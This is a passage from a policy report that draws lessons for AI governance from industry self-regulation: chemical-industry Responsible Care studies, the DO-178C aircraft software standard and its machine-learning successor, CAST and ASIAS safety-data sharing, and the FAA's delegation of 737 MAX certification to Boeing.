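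The business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. King and Lenox weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the level expected for its size and line of business. They needed this comparison because pollution was falling across the industry, so a drop among members would not by itself show that the program worked.

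King and Lenox found that companies in the program tended to pollute more than others in the same lines of business. Members improved no faster than nonmembers, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the program's reputation without making the improvements.

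Members and nonmembers may differ in ways that such a comparison misses. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the program, an even worse result than King and Lenox had found.

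But their companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants each year, or 69 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. Responsible Care may therefore have helped companies do what was already in their interest. The association later began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

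The chip makers had a numerical target and an inexpensive way to meet much of it, while Responsible Care's codes mostly described how to manage a plant. That may explain why the chip pledge appeared to work better, but the evidence for it is weaker. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care because federal law made every large plant report its releases by name. They could not make that comparison for the 1999 chip pledge because outsiders mostly saw only totals. Researchers would need comparable company-level data to tell whether AI developers that signed the voluntary Accord became safer than those that did not.

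## How industry-written rules for aircraft software became a route to legal approval

An aircraft maker can't put an airliner into passenger service until a regulator has approved the design, whereas a chip maker that ignored the greenhouse gas pledge could go on selling chips. Companies usually get aircraft software approved by following DO-178C, a standard that manufacturers, suppliers and regulators wrote together. The law does not require them to use it, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to comply with its regulations.

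### Who writes the standards

RTCA, originally the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, is a private American association that develops standards for aviation electronics. EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, does similar work in Europe, and neither body can ground an aircraft. They run joint committees and publish the same text under two numbers, so RTCA's DO-178C is also EUROCAE's ED-12C.

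The committees decide by consensus. Mark Lillis, an engineering director at the supplier Goodrich, wrote in Aviation Today that the DO-178C committee had more than 100 active members. Hundreds of other members commented, as did members of the public who reviewed the final draft. Each team included experts from the regulators, who could object to a proposal while engineers were still drafting it. This saves time, but it means regulators later decide whether to recognize a standard that their own colleagues helped write.

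Employers generally pay for members' time, and RTCA sells the finished documents. RTCA published the first version of DO-178 in 1981, according to its *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*.

### From the 2004 mandate to recognition

Companies had used DO-178B, the existing version of the standard, since 1992. By 2004, engineers had adopted techniques that it did not cover well, and regulators had filled the gaps with scattered papers. That December, RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee to update the standard (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*).

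The committee's directives were to keep the new version compatible with the old one and to consider the economic impact "without compromising system safety." The planners also wanted to update the standard "without raising the bar." They believed DO-178B already demanded the right amount of effort for the confidence it gave.

The committee had intended to merge DO-178 with a related standard for ground systems such as air traffic control, but RTCA and EUROCAE rejected the idea, partly because some industry representatives feared side effects on projects already under way. The committee had also planned to write down the reason for each objective at the start to help settle arguments about the text, but it finished the explanations too late for that.

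RTCA published DO-178C in December 2011, with supplements on three newer programming techniques. The FAA recognized it in July 2013, more than eight years after the committee that wrote it got its mandate.

### How a voluntary document becomes close to compulsory

FAA regulations require aircraft systems to work as intended and catastrophic failures to be extremely unlikely, but they don't explain how to show this for software. The FAA's 2017 circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, calls the industry-written DO-178 standard "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. A company that chooses this method must follow it "in all applicable respects," so it cannot skip the expensive objectives.

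A company that proposes an alternative to DO-178C has to negotiate with the FAA over what evidence is sufficient. Until they agree, its engineers may not know which tests and records they will need, while a competitor using DO-178C can start producing them immediately. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognizes the same text, so a company can use largely the same evidence in both markets. Suppliers have another reason to use DO-178C, because the aircraft makers that buy their equipment must get that equipment approved too.

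The FAA keeps the final decision. It chooses whether and when to recognize a new edition of the standard, and it can do so without changing the law because the circular is not a regulation. It can ask to see any of the data behind a company's claims. It can also set its own rule for how much rigor each kind of failure requires, which overrides the one in DO-178C. The FAA delegates much of the routine checking to company engineers, but it can refuse to approve the aircraft.

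The FAA accepts industry-written standards as a route to approval well beyond software. In November 2026 it accepted updated standards for small airplanes that cover stall behavior, structures and electrical systems, according to *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026).

Recognition has this much force only because the law already requires companies to show that their aircraft are safe. The AI export program doesn't require companies to show that their models are safe. Even if the Commerce Department recognized an excellent standard for testing AI, exporters would have no legal requirement to meet by following it.

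### Five levels of software

The amount of work DO-178C requires depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers identify each function on the aircraft and ask what would happen if it stopped working or malfunctioned, a step that The Air Current calls a functional hazard assessment. DO-178C then sets a number of objectives for each level of severity. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

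| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as a slight inconvenience for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

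The number of objectives rises most from Level D to Level C. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, but it requires many more independent checks and more demanding tests.

At Level A, engineers must link every system requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to the code and the tests. They must also be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Zietsman notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) that code with no requirement behind it counts as a defect even if it works correctly.

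### Wing spoilers and a seat-back map

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing to reduce lift. Suppose the hazard assessment puts their software at Level A because the aircraft could crash if they all rose in flight. The software should raise them only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the throttle is at idle, but a programmer types "or" by mistake.

| Wheels on ground | Throttle at idle | Correct result | Result with the mistake |
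|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Raise | Raise |
| No | No | Keep down | Keep down |
| Yes | No | Keep down | Raise |
| No | Yes | Keep down | Raise |

At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. The first row alone could run the command that raises the spoilers, but it would not expose the mistake. Level B also requires each decision to come out both true and false, and the first two rows meet that requirement without exposing the mistake. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the result on its own. Those tests must include the last two rows, either of which exposes the mistake.

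Engineers call the Level A rule modified condition/decision coverage. For a decision with *n* conditions, it usually takes at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. Good engineers working on lower-level software might still run the tests that reveal an error, because they base their tests on the requirements, but the coverage rule would not require it.

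A seat-back map that shows passengers the wrong city puts nobody in danger, so its software falls under Level E and has no objectives to meet. But if the map runs on the same computer that controls the spoilers, the company must show that a fault in the map cannot disturb them. The 1992 text called for engineers to ensure that breaches of this separation "are prevented or isolated." The DO-178C committee dropped "or isolated" because the words seemed to imply that some breaches were acceptable.

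The hazard assessment therefore matters as much as the tests. If a company underestimates how dangerous a failure would be, it can meet every objective for a level that is too lenient.

### Slow revision and a fixed bar

DO-178C came out 19 years after DO-178B, and Lillis wrote that its authors expected it to last about 20 more. The FAA still lets a company use its DO-178B process for new software if the process has no known deficiencies, has not changed significantly and has already produced certified software at the same level or higher.

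Defenders of DO-178C can reply that its core objectives do not depend on any particular technology. RTCA can add a supplement for a new technique without revising the main text, and regulators can settle urgent questions on a single project without waiting for a committee to agree. Much of DO-178C collected guidance that regulators had already issued this way, so practice had changed faster than the publication dates suggest.

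The revision of DO-178B was meant to update the standard "without raising the bar." The number of objectives still rose from 66 to 71 at Level A, though it fell from 28 to 26 at Level D. Some of the new objectives were already requirements in DO-178B but had not been listed as objectives. Keeping the overall effort about the same was reasonable for a standard with a good safety record. An AI committee would have a weaker case for doing the same, because it would have no comparable record and the models' capabilities would keep changing.

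### Why the standard checks the process

DO-178C mostly governs how a company develops and tests its software, and critics can fairly ask why regulators don't simply measure how often the finished product fails. For the most dangerous failures, that would take far too long. Regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

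e^(−λT).

To be 95 percent confident that software fails less than once per billion hours on average, testers would have to run it for about 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand test rigs running day and night would still need more than three centuries. The test has to be that long because software that failed once per billion hours on average would still have a 5 percent chance of getting through 3 billion hours without a failure.

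A careful process can find many mistakes sooner, but it mainly shows that the code matches its requirements. It offers less protection if the requirements are wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software did what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to bad data from a faulty sensor.

The strongest evidence for DO-178 is its service record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software developed and certified under the standard. That record is impressive given how many flights have depended on such software. But it excludes the 737 MAX crashes if "failure" means only that a program departed from its requirements. Backup systems and trained pilots also help prevent crashes. Almost no airliners use software certified another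 way, so researchers have little to compare the record with.

### Small firms and incumbents

A company that sells 50 aircraft needs much the same software evidence as one that sells 5,000, so the evidence costs it about 100 times as much per aircraft. The FAA's transition rules also favor established companies, which can keep using a DO-178B process they have already paid for, while a company creating its first process should follow DO-178C.

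Standards bodies have tried to reduce the burden. In July 2026 EUROCAE released a draft for drones, small rotorcraft and privately flown aircraft, setting out the minimum software processes for lower-risk uses (*EUROCAE's Open Consultation for ED-356*, 2026). But lighter rules can leave gaps. Some simpler aircraft are exempt from development assurance, the formal process of preventing design errors. *WK98413* (2026), a proposal at the standards body ASTM, reports that regulators see a possible problem as complex technology reaches those aircraft.

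Large companies have more engineers to send to standards committees, and they openly try to influence the rules. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* calls for regulators to use industry standards wherever possible and opposes stricter safety requirements for AI than for conventional systems with the same risk. The association also warns against a "global race to the bottom," so it does not want the weakest possible rules. Its members may benefit from strict rules that they already know how to meet.

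Industry's influence on DO-178C does not prove regulatory capture. The committee that wrote the standard considered cost and protected existing projects, but Carpenter and Moss's test would also require evidence that industry had moved the standard away from the public interest. The regulators who took part could have refused to recognize the finished standard.

The FAA and EASA have also tried to make it easier to use standards from other industries. In June 2019 they set up a task force with industry representatives, which extracted 20 general criteria from three sources: DO-178C, its counterpart for electronic hardware, and the regulators' own guidance. The task force tried the criteria on ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. This approach might let a company use a graphics driver developed for cars without redoing all the work under DO-178C.

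EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024) proposes a process for recognizing another standard. Industry associations nominate a candidate, and a working group compares it with the criteria and identifies gaps. The regulators and companies then study practical examples and try ways to fill the gaps in real certification projects. If enough of these projects go well, the FAA and EASA write joint guidance recognizing the standard.

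The regulators set the criteria, but industry associations control which standards enter the process. The regulators do not plan to use the criteria to judge individual products. A small company with its own method would still have to negotiate its case separately or persuade an association to support it.

### Whether the route works for machine learning

Machine learning breaks the link from requirement to code that DO-178C relies on. Training a neural network on examples produces a large set of numbers that nobody can match to individual requirements. The coverage tests also lose their value. In the spoiler example, coverage helped because it forced engineers to try the revealing cases. But in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can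 achieve 100 percent coverage.

In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, created a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. SAE calls the committee G-34 and the draft standard ARP6983, while EUROCAE calls them WG-114 and ED-324. Engineers from Airbus and Thales, an aerospace and defense company, chair EUROCAE's group.

The first edition of ARP6983 / ED-324 will cover only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before installation. It will go no higher than Level C, so it will not cover software that could cause a crash by itself. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE then opened the draft to comments from nonmembers (*EUROCAE's Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025).

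The committee planned to publish the document in June 2026, but in December EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

Neither regulator was fully satisfied with the draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aerospace companies, report that the FAA thought the draft focused too much on the development process and too little on the model that would fly. The agency wants companies to set requirements for properties such as a model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA accepts a standard built largely around process for conventional software, but it seems unwilling to rely on process as much for a learned system.

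The FAA has meanwhile used its freedom to accept other methods. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and the company and the FAA agreed on how to show that the network complied with the regulations. They chose a Level D function because the pilot could always ignore a bad recommendation. Cofer works for Collins, so this account comes partly from the company that reached the agreement with the FAA.

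EASA worried that the committee would finish too late to support the agency's AI rules. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal based on its existing guidance, and it took comments until March 2026. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). An industry standard could still become a means of compliance with those rules, but EASA has already begun deciding what companies using the standard would have to prove.

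Many of the most capable AI models would fall outside the first edition, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties. EASA added this method to its guidance in June 2026, but the industry committee does not expect to publish its analysis of it until June 2027.

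## How airlines, manufacturers and regulators pooled safety data

DO-178C covers software before an aircraft carries passengers, but some hazards appear only in everyday flying. In 1997 the US government and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to reduce those risks. Its members study accidents together, choose safety measures and adopt them voluntarily. The risk of dying on a US airline flight later fell by 83 percent. Admirers often credit CAST for this, but better aircraft and binding rules also contributed.

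### The 80 percent goal

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), recalls in AeroSafety World (2007) that government and industry easily agreed to work together but found it much harder to decide how.

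CAST's members included Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations, the FAA, NASA and the Defense Department. Pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions were also members, so the people whose mistakes CAST studied had a say in the remedies. Every member sent senior officials who could commit their organization to specific actions, and CAST expected all members to support the decisions they had agreed on. Members spoke in confidence and could not pass on another member's sensitive data without permission.

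### From ten crashes to a warning in the cockpit

One of the first problems CAST studied was crashes in which pilots unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground. A team reconstructed ten well-documented cases from several countries step by step. For every mistake or omission, it listed measures that might have prevented the crash. By November 1998 it had 106 possible measures, each with an estimate of its effectiveness.

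A second team assessed whether each measure was feasible, considering the technology, cost, schedule, effect on operations and public acceptance. It also favored measures that companies could adopt without a lengthy regulatory process. The team settled on eight projects and set out who would do what for each, by when and at what cost.

Other teams soon proposed hundreds more measures, so CAST set up a permanent group of analysts to rank them. The analysts gave each past accident a severity score and estimated how much each measure would have reduced the risk of that accident. Suppose one crash killed everyone on board and scores 1, while another killed half and scores 0.5. A measure with a 60 percent chance of preventing the first and a 20 percent chance of preventing the second would remove 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of the total score of 1.5, or about 47 percent of the risk.

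CAST then compared the benefits with the costs and left out measures that were very expensive but added little safety. It expected the approved plan to cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and to reduce the average cost of accidents from $90 to $32 per flight, saving more than $670 million a year.

One of the projects concerned terrain awareness and warning systems, which compare an aircraft's position with a digital map and alert pilots who are getting too close to the ground. Adoption was not entirely voluntary, because in 2000 the FAA issued a rule that required the systems on airliners by 2005.

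The device seems to have worked extremely well. In the four years before Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reviewed the record, more than 90 percent of the world's commercial jets had it, but none of the ten jets that flew into terrain had a working system. If the device made no difference, about nine of those ten would be expected to have had it. The jets without it were probably older and may have flown to more dangerous airports, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit.

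### How airlines share data without exposing themselves

Accident reports are a poor guide to new hazards because they come only after an accident. In 2007 the FAA and industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) to find warning signs in data from ordinary flights. Its most sensitive data come from flight recorders and crews' written reports. By January 2013 it held more than 136,000 crew reports and recorder data from over 9 million flights (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*).

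MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the FAA, holds the data. Airlines remove information that identifies them and their crews before submitting their data. Each airline keeps ownership of its data, and other participants cannot see it directly, as ASIAS's *About* explains. A board of officials, airlines, manufacturers and unions decides what MITRE may study, and CAST decides whether the findings on commercial flights call for action.

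ASIAS helped fix an unexpected problem with the terrain warnings. Pilots in Northern California were reporting more alerts that seemed wrong or overly cautious, and pilots who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them. Analysts found what was setting off the alerts and used that to identify other locations around the country with the same problem. CAST then adopted two measures to reduce nuisance alerts, and reports of them fell, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

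### Which errors the FAA forgives

Pilots would report few of their own mistakes if they could lose their license for each report. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees can report safety violations to their airline and the FAA without fear of punishment. Airlines have a similar program for disclosing their own violations. Under its regulations, the FAA also cannot use flight recorder data from an approved program to penalize an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

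In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of a runway and reported it to the FAA, saying they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have misled the next crew too. A crew afraid to report the mistake might have kept quiet, since the airport had no control tower where someone could have seen the landing.

The protection covers honest mistakes, flawed procedures and misunderstandings. It does not cover intentional recklessness, flagrant violations or a refusal to fix the problem, and the employee program also excludes crimes, drug or alcohol use and deliberate falsification. The FAA can take legal action in such cases and can shut down an airline that is unwilling or unable to follow the law.

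The boundary was not always clear in practice. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that poor guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse" of the employee program. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* says the auditors wanted the FAA to clarify which incidents the program excluded and to remind employees that it was not an amnesty.

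### What confidentiality costs the regulator

The secrecy that encourages airlines to share data also keeps the data from most FAA inspectors. In 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts had access to the confidential part of ASIAS. The Office of Inspector General surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 74 percent of those who knew of ASIAS said that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. Inspectors could learn, for example, that other airlines were having trouble with an aircraft type flown by the airline they oversee.

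The FAA had promised to share such trends with inspectors by the end of 2010, then postponed the deadline to 2015. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still did not have them. The delay is hard to justify by confidentiality, because a national trend need not identify any airline. AI developers that pool incident reports would also have to decide how much to show regulators.

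The FAA also could not make airlines share data or improve what they sent. In 2013 participating airlines accounted for 95 percent of US airline operations, but ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41 percent. Some airlines had no recorder program, and some older aircraft lacked the equipment. ASIAS had no recorder data for several aircraft types that each made at least 100,000 flights a year.

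### What the 83 percent figure measures

The Gore commission's goal concerned the rate of fatal accidents, but CAST later switched to a measure it called fatality risk. For each accident, analysts take the share of people on board who died. They add up these shares and divide by the number of flights:

fatality risk = (sum of shares killed) ÷ (number of flights).

Fatality risk is a person's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. To calculate it, analysts add up the share of people on board killed in each accident and divide by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1, and one that kills 2 of 100 people counts as 0.02. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, a set of slides on the website of the UN's aviation agency, lists 62 US airline accidents that killed people on board from 1987 to 2000. They add up to 43.9 over about 118 million flights, a risk of one in 2.7 million.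 An 83 percent fall from that level would leave a risk of about one in 16 million.

The FAA dates the fall from 1998 to 2008, but CAST measured progress against the accidents of 1987 to 1996, and later against those of 1987 to 2000. A multi-year baseline makes the comparison less sensitive to the unusual run of crashes in the mid-1990s. The calculation excludes deaths from attacks and other security events, including those of September 11, 2001.

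It is less clear how much of the 83 percent fall was observed rather than modeled. In 2007 CAST reported a 73 percent reduction, which it had calculated from the measures in place and their estimated effectiveness. That figure is not evidence that the measures worked, because the calculation assumes they did. The FAA describes the later 83 percent as a fall in the risk itself.

Airline deaths became very rare. The federal progress report *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021) lists between 0.1 and 0.76 deaths per 100 million people on board US airlines in each fiscal year from 2016 to 2020, against targets of about 6. The low risk in 2008 therefore seems unlikely to have been only luck.

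### How much credit CAST deserves

The FAA attributed the improvement to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities." Other accounts omit this qualification, including an FAA text published by NHTSA (2016), the road safety regulator, which credits CAST's approach with the whole 83 percent. According to NASA, the airlines' trade association nominated CAST for the 2008 Collier Trophy, a leading aviation award, which CAST won.

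Flying had also been getting safer long before CAST. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) cites industry statistics showing a more than 40-fold improvement over several decades, compared with about sixfold for the 83 percent fall. But the earlier progress had stalled. The chance of dying on a US domestic jet flight was about one in seven million in both the decade to 1986 and the decade to 1996, so the long trend alone does not explain the later drop.

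Terrain warnings show why the credit is hard to divide. CAST identified the device as valuable in its analysis, manufacturers built it, and the FAA required it. A voluntary agreement might have persuaded most airlines to install it, but the FAA's rule also covered any that would have refused. Researchers compared members with nonmembers for Responsible Care, but they cannot easily do the same for CAST because it included nearly the whole industry. CAST probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, especially for choosing which problems to tackle first, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the fall.

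### Why airlines joined without a penalty for staying out

Airlines have a strong interest of their own in preventing crashes, which destroy aircraft, lead to lawsuits and scare passengers away from the whole industry. CAST also estimates that its measures cost far less than the accidents they would prevent. The chip makers were harmed much less by the greenhouse gases they emitted than airlines are by crashes.

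An airline gains from its rivals' safety whether or not it shares data, so fear for the industry's reputation would not stop it from free-riding. ASIAS gave airlines a reason to share by letting participants compare their own flights with an anonymous average for similar airlines, much as SEMATECH's members compared their factories. Rosenkrans (2015) reports in *Peripheral Vision* that business jet operators were joining too, attracted by the program's methods, low cost and tight security.

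Regulation also made CAST's decisions less voluntary than they looked. By March 2018 the FAA required every scheduled US airline to have a system for identifying and dealing with hazards. Inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified. An airline may choose a different remedy from CAST's, but it can face closer surveillance if it has not considered those risks.

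### Hazards the pooled data missed

The FAA published its account of two decades of progress in August 2018, less than three months before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. ASIAS was poorly suited to finding the MAX's faulty design. Airlines had flown the aircraft for only about 17 months before the first crash, and its software became dangerous only when a sensor gave bad data. Both MAX aircraft that crashed belonged to foreign airlines, while ASIAS mostly covered US operators and had only five manufacturers as participants in 2018. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) warns more generally that existing data and methods cannot predict the risks of sufficiently novel technology.

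An Army helicopter hit a regional jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, but a lack of data does not explain the collision. FlightGlobal (2025) reported that National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators found 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. The count depends heavily on how close encounters are defined. Most of these aircraft were not about to collide, but helicopters on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of an airliner about five or six times a month.

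Pilots had also reported the danger. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that a search of ASIAS after the crash found 85 pilot reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport since February 2020. ASIAS had access to automatic measurements of the distance between aircraft, but its staff did not actively monitor them. The regional airline took part in ASIAS but could not see those measurements. The Army did not take part, even though the Defense Department had joined CAST early on.

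CAST's method of ranking risks may have contributed. Midair collisions made up less than 3 percent of the fatality risk from 1987 to 2000, so CAST, which concentrated on what had caused the most deaths, had little reason to put them first. But the FAA's air traffic managers had more direct warnings. After a near miss in 2013, a group that included controllers at the airport proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route, and the FAA did not act. Homendy called the agency's failure to use the data "stronger than an oversight."

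The government and industry have since merged CAST into the US Aviation Safety Team, which also covers private aircraft, helicopters and drones, according to Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team*. The wider membership could bring in some of the operators missing from ASIAS. The NTSB has also asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit how the FAA's air traffic organization shares safety data. The NTSB also wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and list them all in a public database, so that outsiders could spot a dangerous route without permission from the companies that supplied the data.

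## What happened when Boeing checked its own aircraft for the regulator

ASIAS collects data from aircraft already in service. Certification is meant to find dangerous designs before they carry passengers, and in the United States the manufacturer's own employees do much of that work on the FAA's behalf. This saves the agency a great deal of labor, but it did not keep the Boeing 737 MAX from entering service with flight-control software that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths.

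### How a company employee comes to act for the FAA

US law lets the FAA authorize qualified outsiders to do certification work, and the agency has relied on them for more than 50 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes how the arrangement changed. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, often company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program to authorize whole companies.

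The company then sets up a unit of employees, known as designees, who act for the FAA. Boeing had so much experience with delegation that it could appoint and manage its designees with little FAA involvement. The designees stayed on Boeing's payroll and answered to Boeing's managers.

Before the FAA certifies a new design, it and the company agree on plans for showing that the design meets the rules. The FAA also decides which items to delegate. Company engineers run the tests and analyses. A designee decides whether the results for each delegated item satisfy the rule, and FAA specialists judge the rest. The FAA is supposed to review the designees' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, before it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery, which the FAA can let designees issue.

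The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk items and handle anything new or critical to safety itself, and it remains responsible for the final decision. But in 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

### Why the FAA delegates, and to how many people

The FAA delegates some of its checks to manufacturers because its staff is limited and a manufacturer's engineers usually know a new aircraft better than anyone in government. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons. Without delegation, the FAA would have to hire many more engineers, largely from the companies it regulates.

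The FAA kept very few people to watch Boeing's designees. Experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they counted 45 employees in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. Boeing had about 1,500 designees, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer. If every designee made one important decision a week, each engineer would have less than 40 minutes to review each decision.

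The FAA doesn't need to repeat every check, so a high ratio is not a failure in itself. But its engineers have to recognize the few decisions that deserve a closer look, and they can do that only if someone keeps them informed. Under the ODA program, Boeing managers and advisers stood between most designees and the FAA's specialists. This spared the specialists many routine questions but made it harder for a worried designee to reach them.

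### How MCAS avoided close scrutiny

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to update its 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward on the wings. In some maneuvers this made the nose tend to pitch up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

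In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They wrote in their minutes that if they emphasized it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." They planned to call it an addition to an existing system when talking to outsiders, and a designee agreed. Boeing later told the House committee that the participants had decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the minutes, they meant to use that name only inside the company.

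Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. The FAA's acting head later acknowledged the mistake. As with the software levels in DO-178C, the amount of checking depended on how much harm engineers thought a failure could do.

That depended on how quickly pilots would react. Federal guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic."

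The House committee's staff traced what happened to this result and other warnings:

| What people at Boeing knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|
| A test pilot had reacted too slowly in the simulator (2012) | Four designees knew, but the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| A designee asked whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS (2015) | Nothing, and Boeing kept the single sensor |
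| A designee asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly (2016) | Nothing, though Boeing made minor adjustments |
| Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the nose at low speed (March 2016) | FAA test pilots knew, but the office overseeing Boeing and the group handling pilot training did not |
| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft (2017) | Nothing, and Boeing went on delivering the aircraft |

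In several of these cases, no rule required the designee to tell the FAA. When Boeing reviewed the concern about repeated activation, it found "No real requirement violation." A regulator that relied on AI companies' employees to test their models would face the same problem unless it required those employees to report alarming results even when no rule had been broken.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. It at first kept the safety documents that covered MCAS but later delegated those too.

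On March 30, 2016, the heads of the MAX program approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who gave permission did not know about the redesign. The House committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

### Two crashes of an aircraft that met the rules

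On October 28, 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving, and the crew landed safely. The captain did not record this fix in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew faced the same fault and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

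On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after several foreign regulators had done so.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general also concluded in 2021 that they had followed the established process. The House committee's staff argued that two crashes of a "compliant" aircraft in less than five months proved that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed." This is a more serious criticism than a skipped step, because stricter enforcement of the same rules might not have prevented the crashes.

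The claim of compliance applies to the design's certification, but not to every aircraft Boeing delivered. The approved design included the sensor warning, so the aircraft on which the warning did not work violated that approval.

### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

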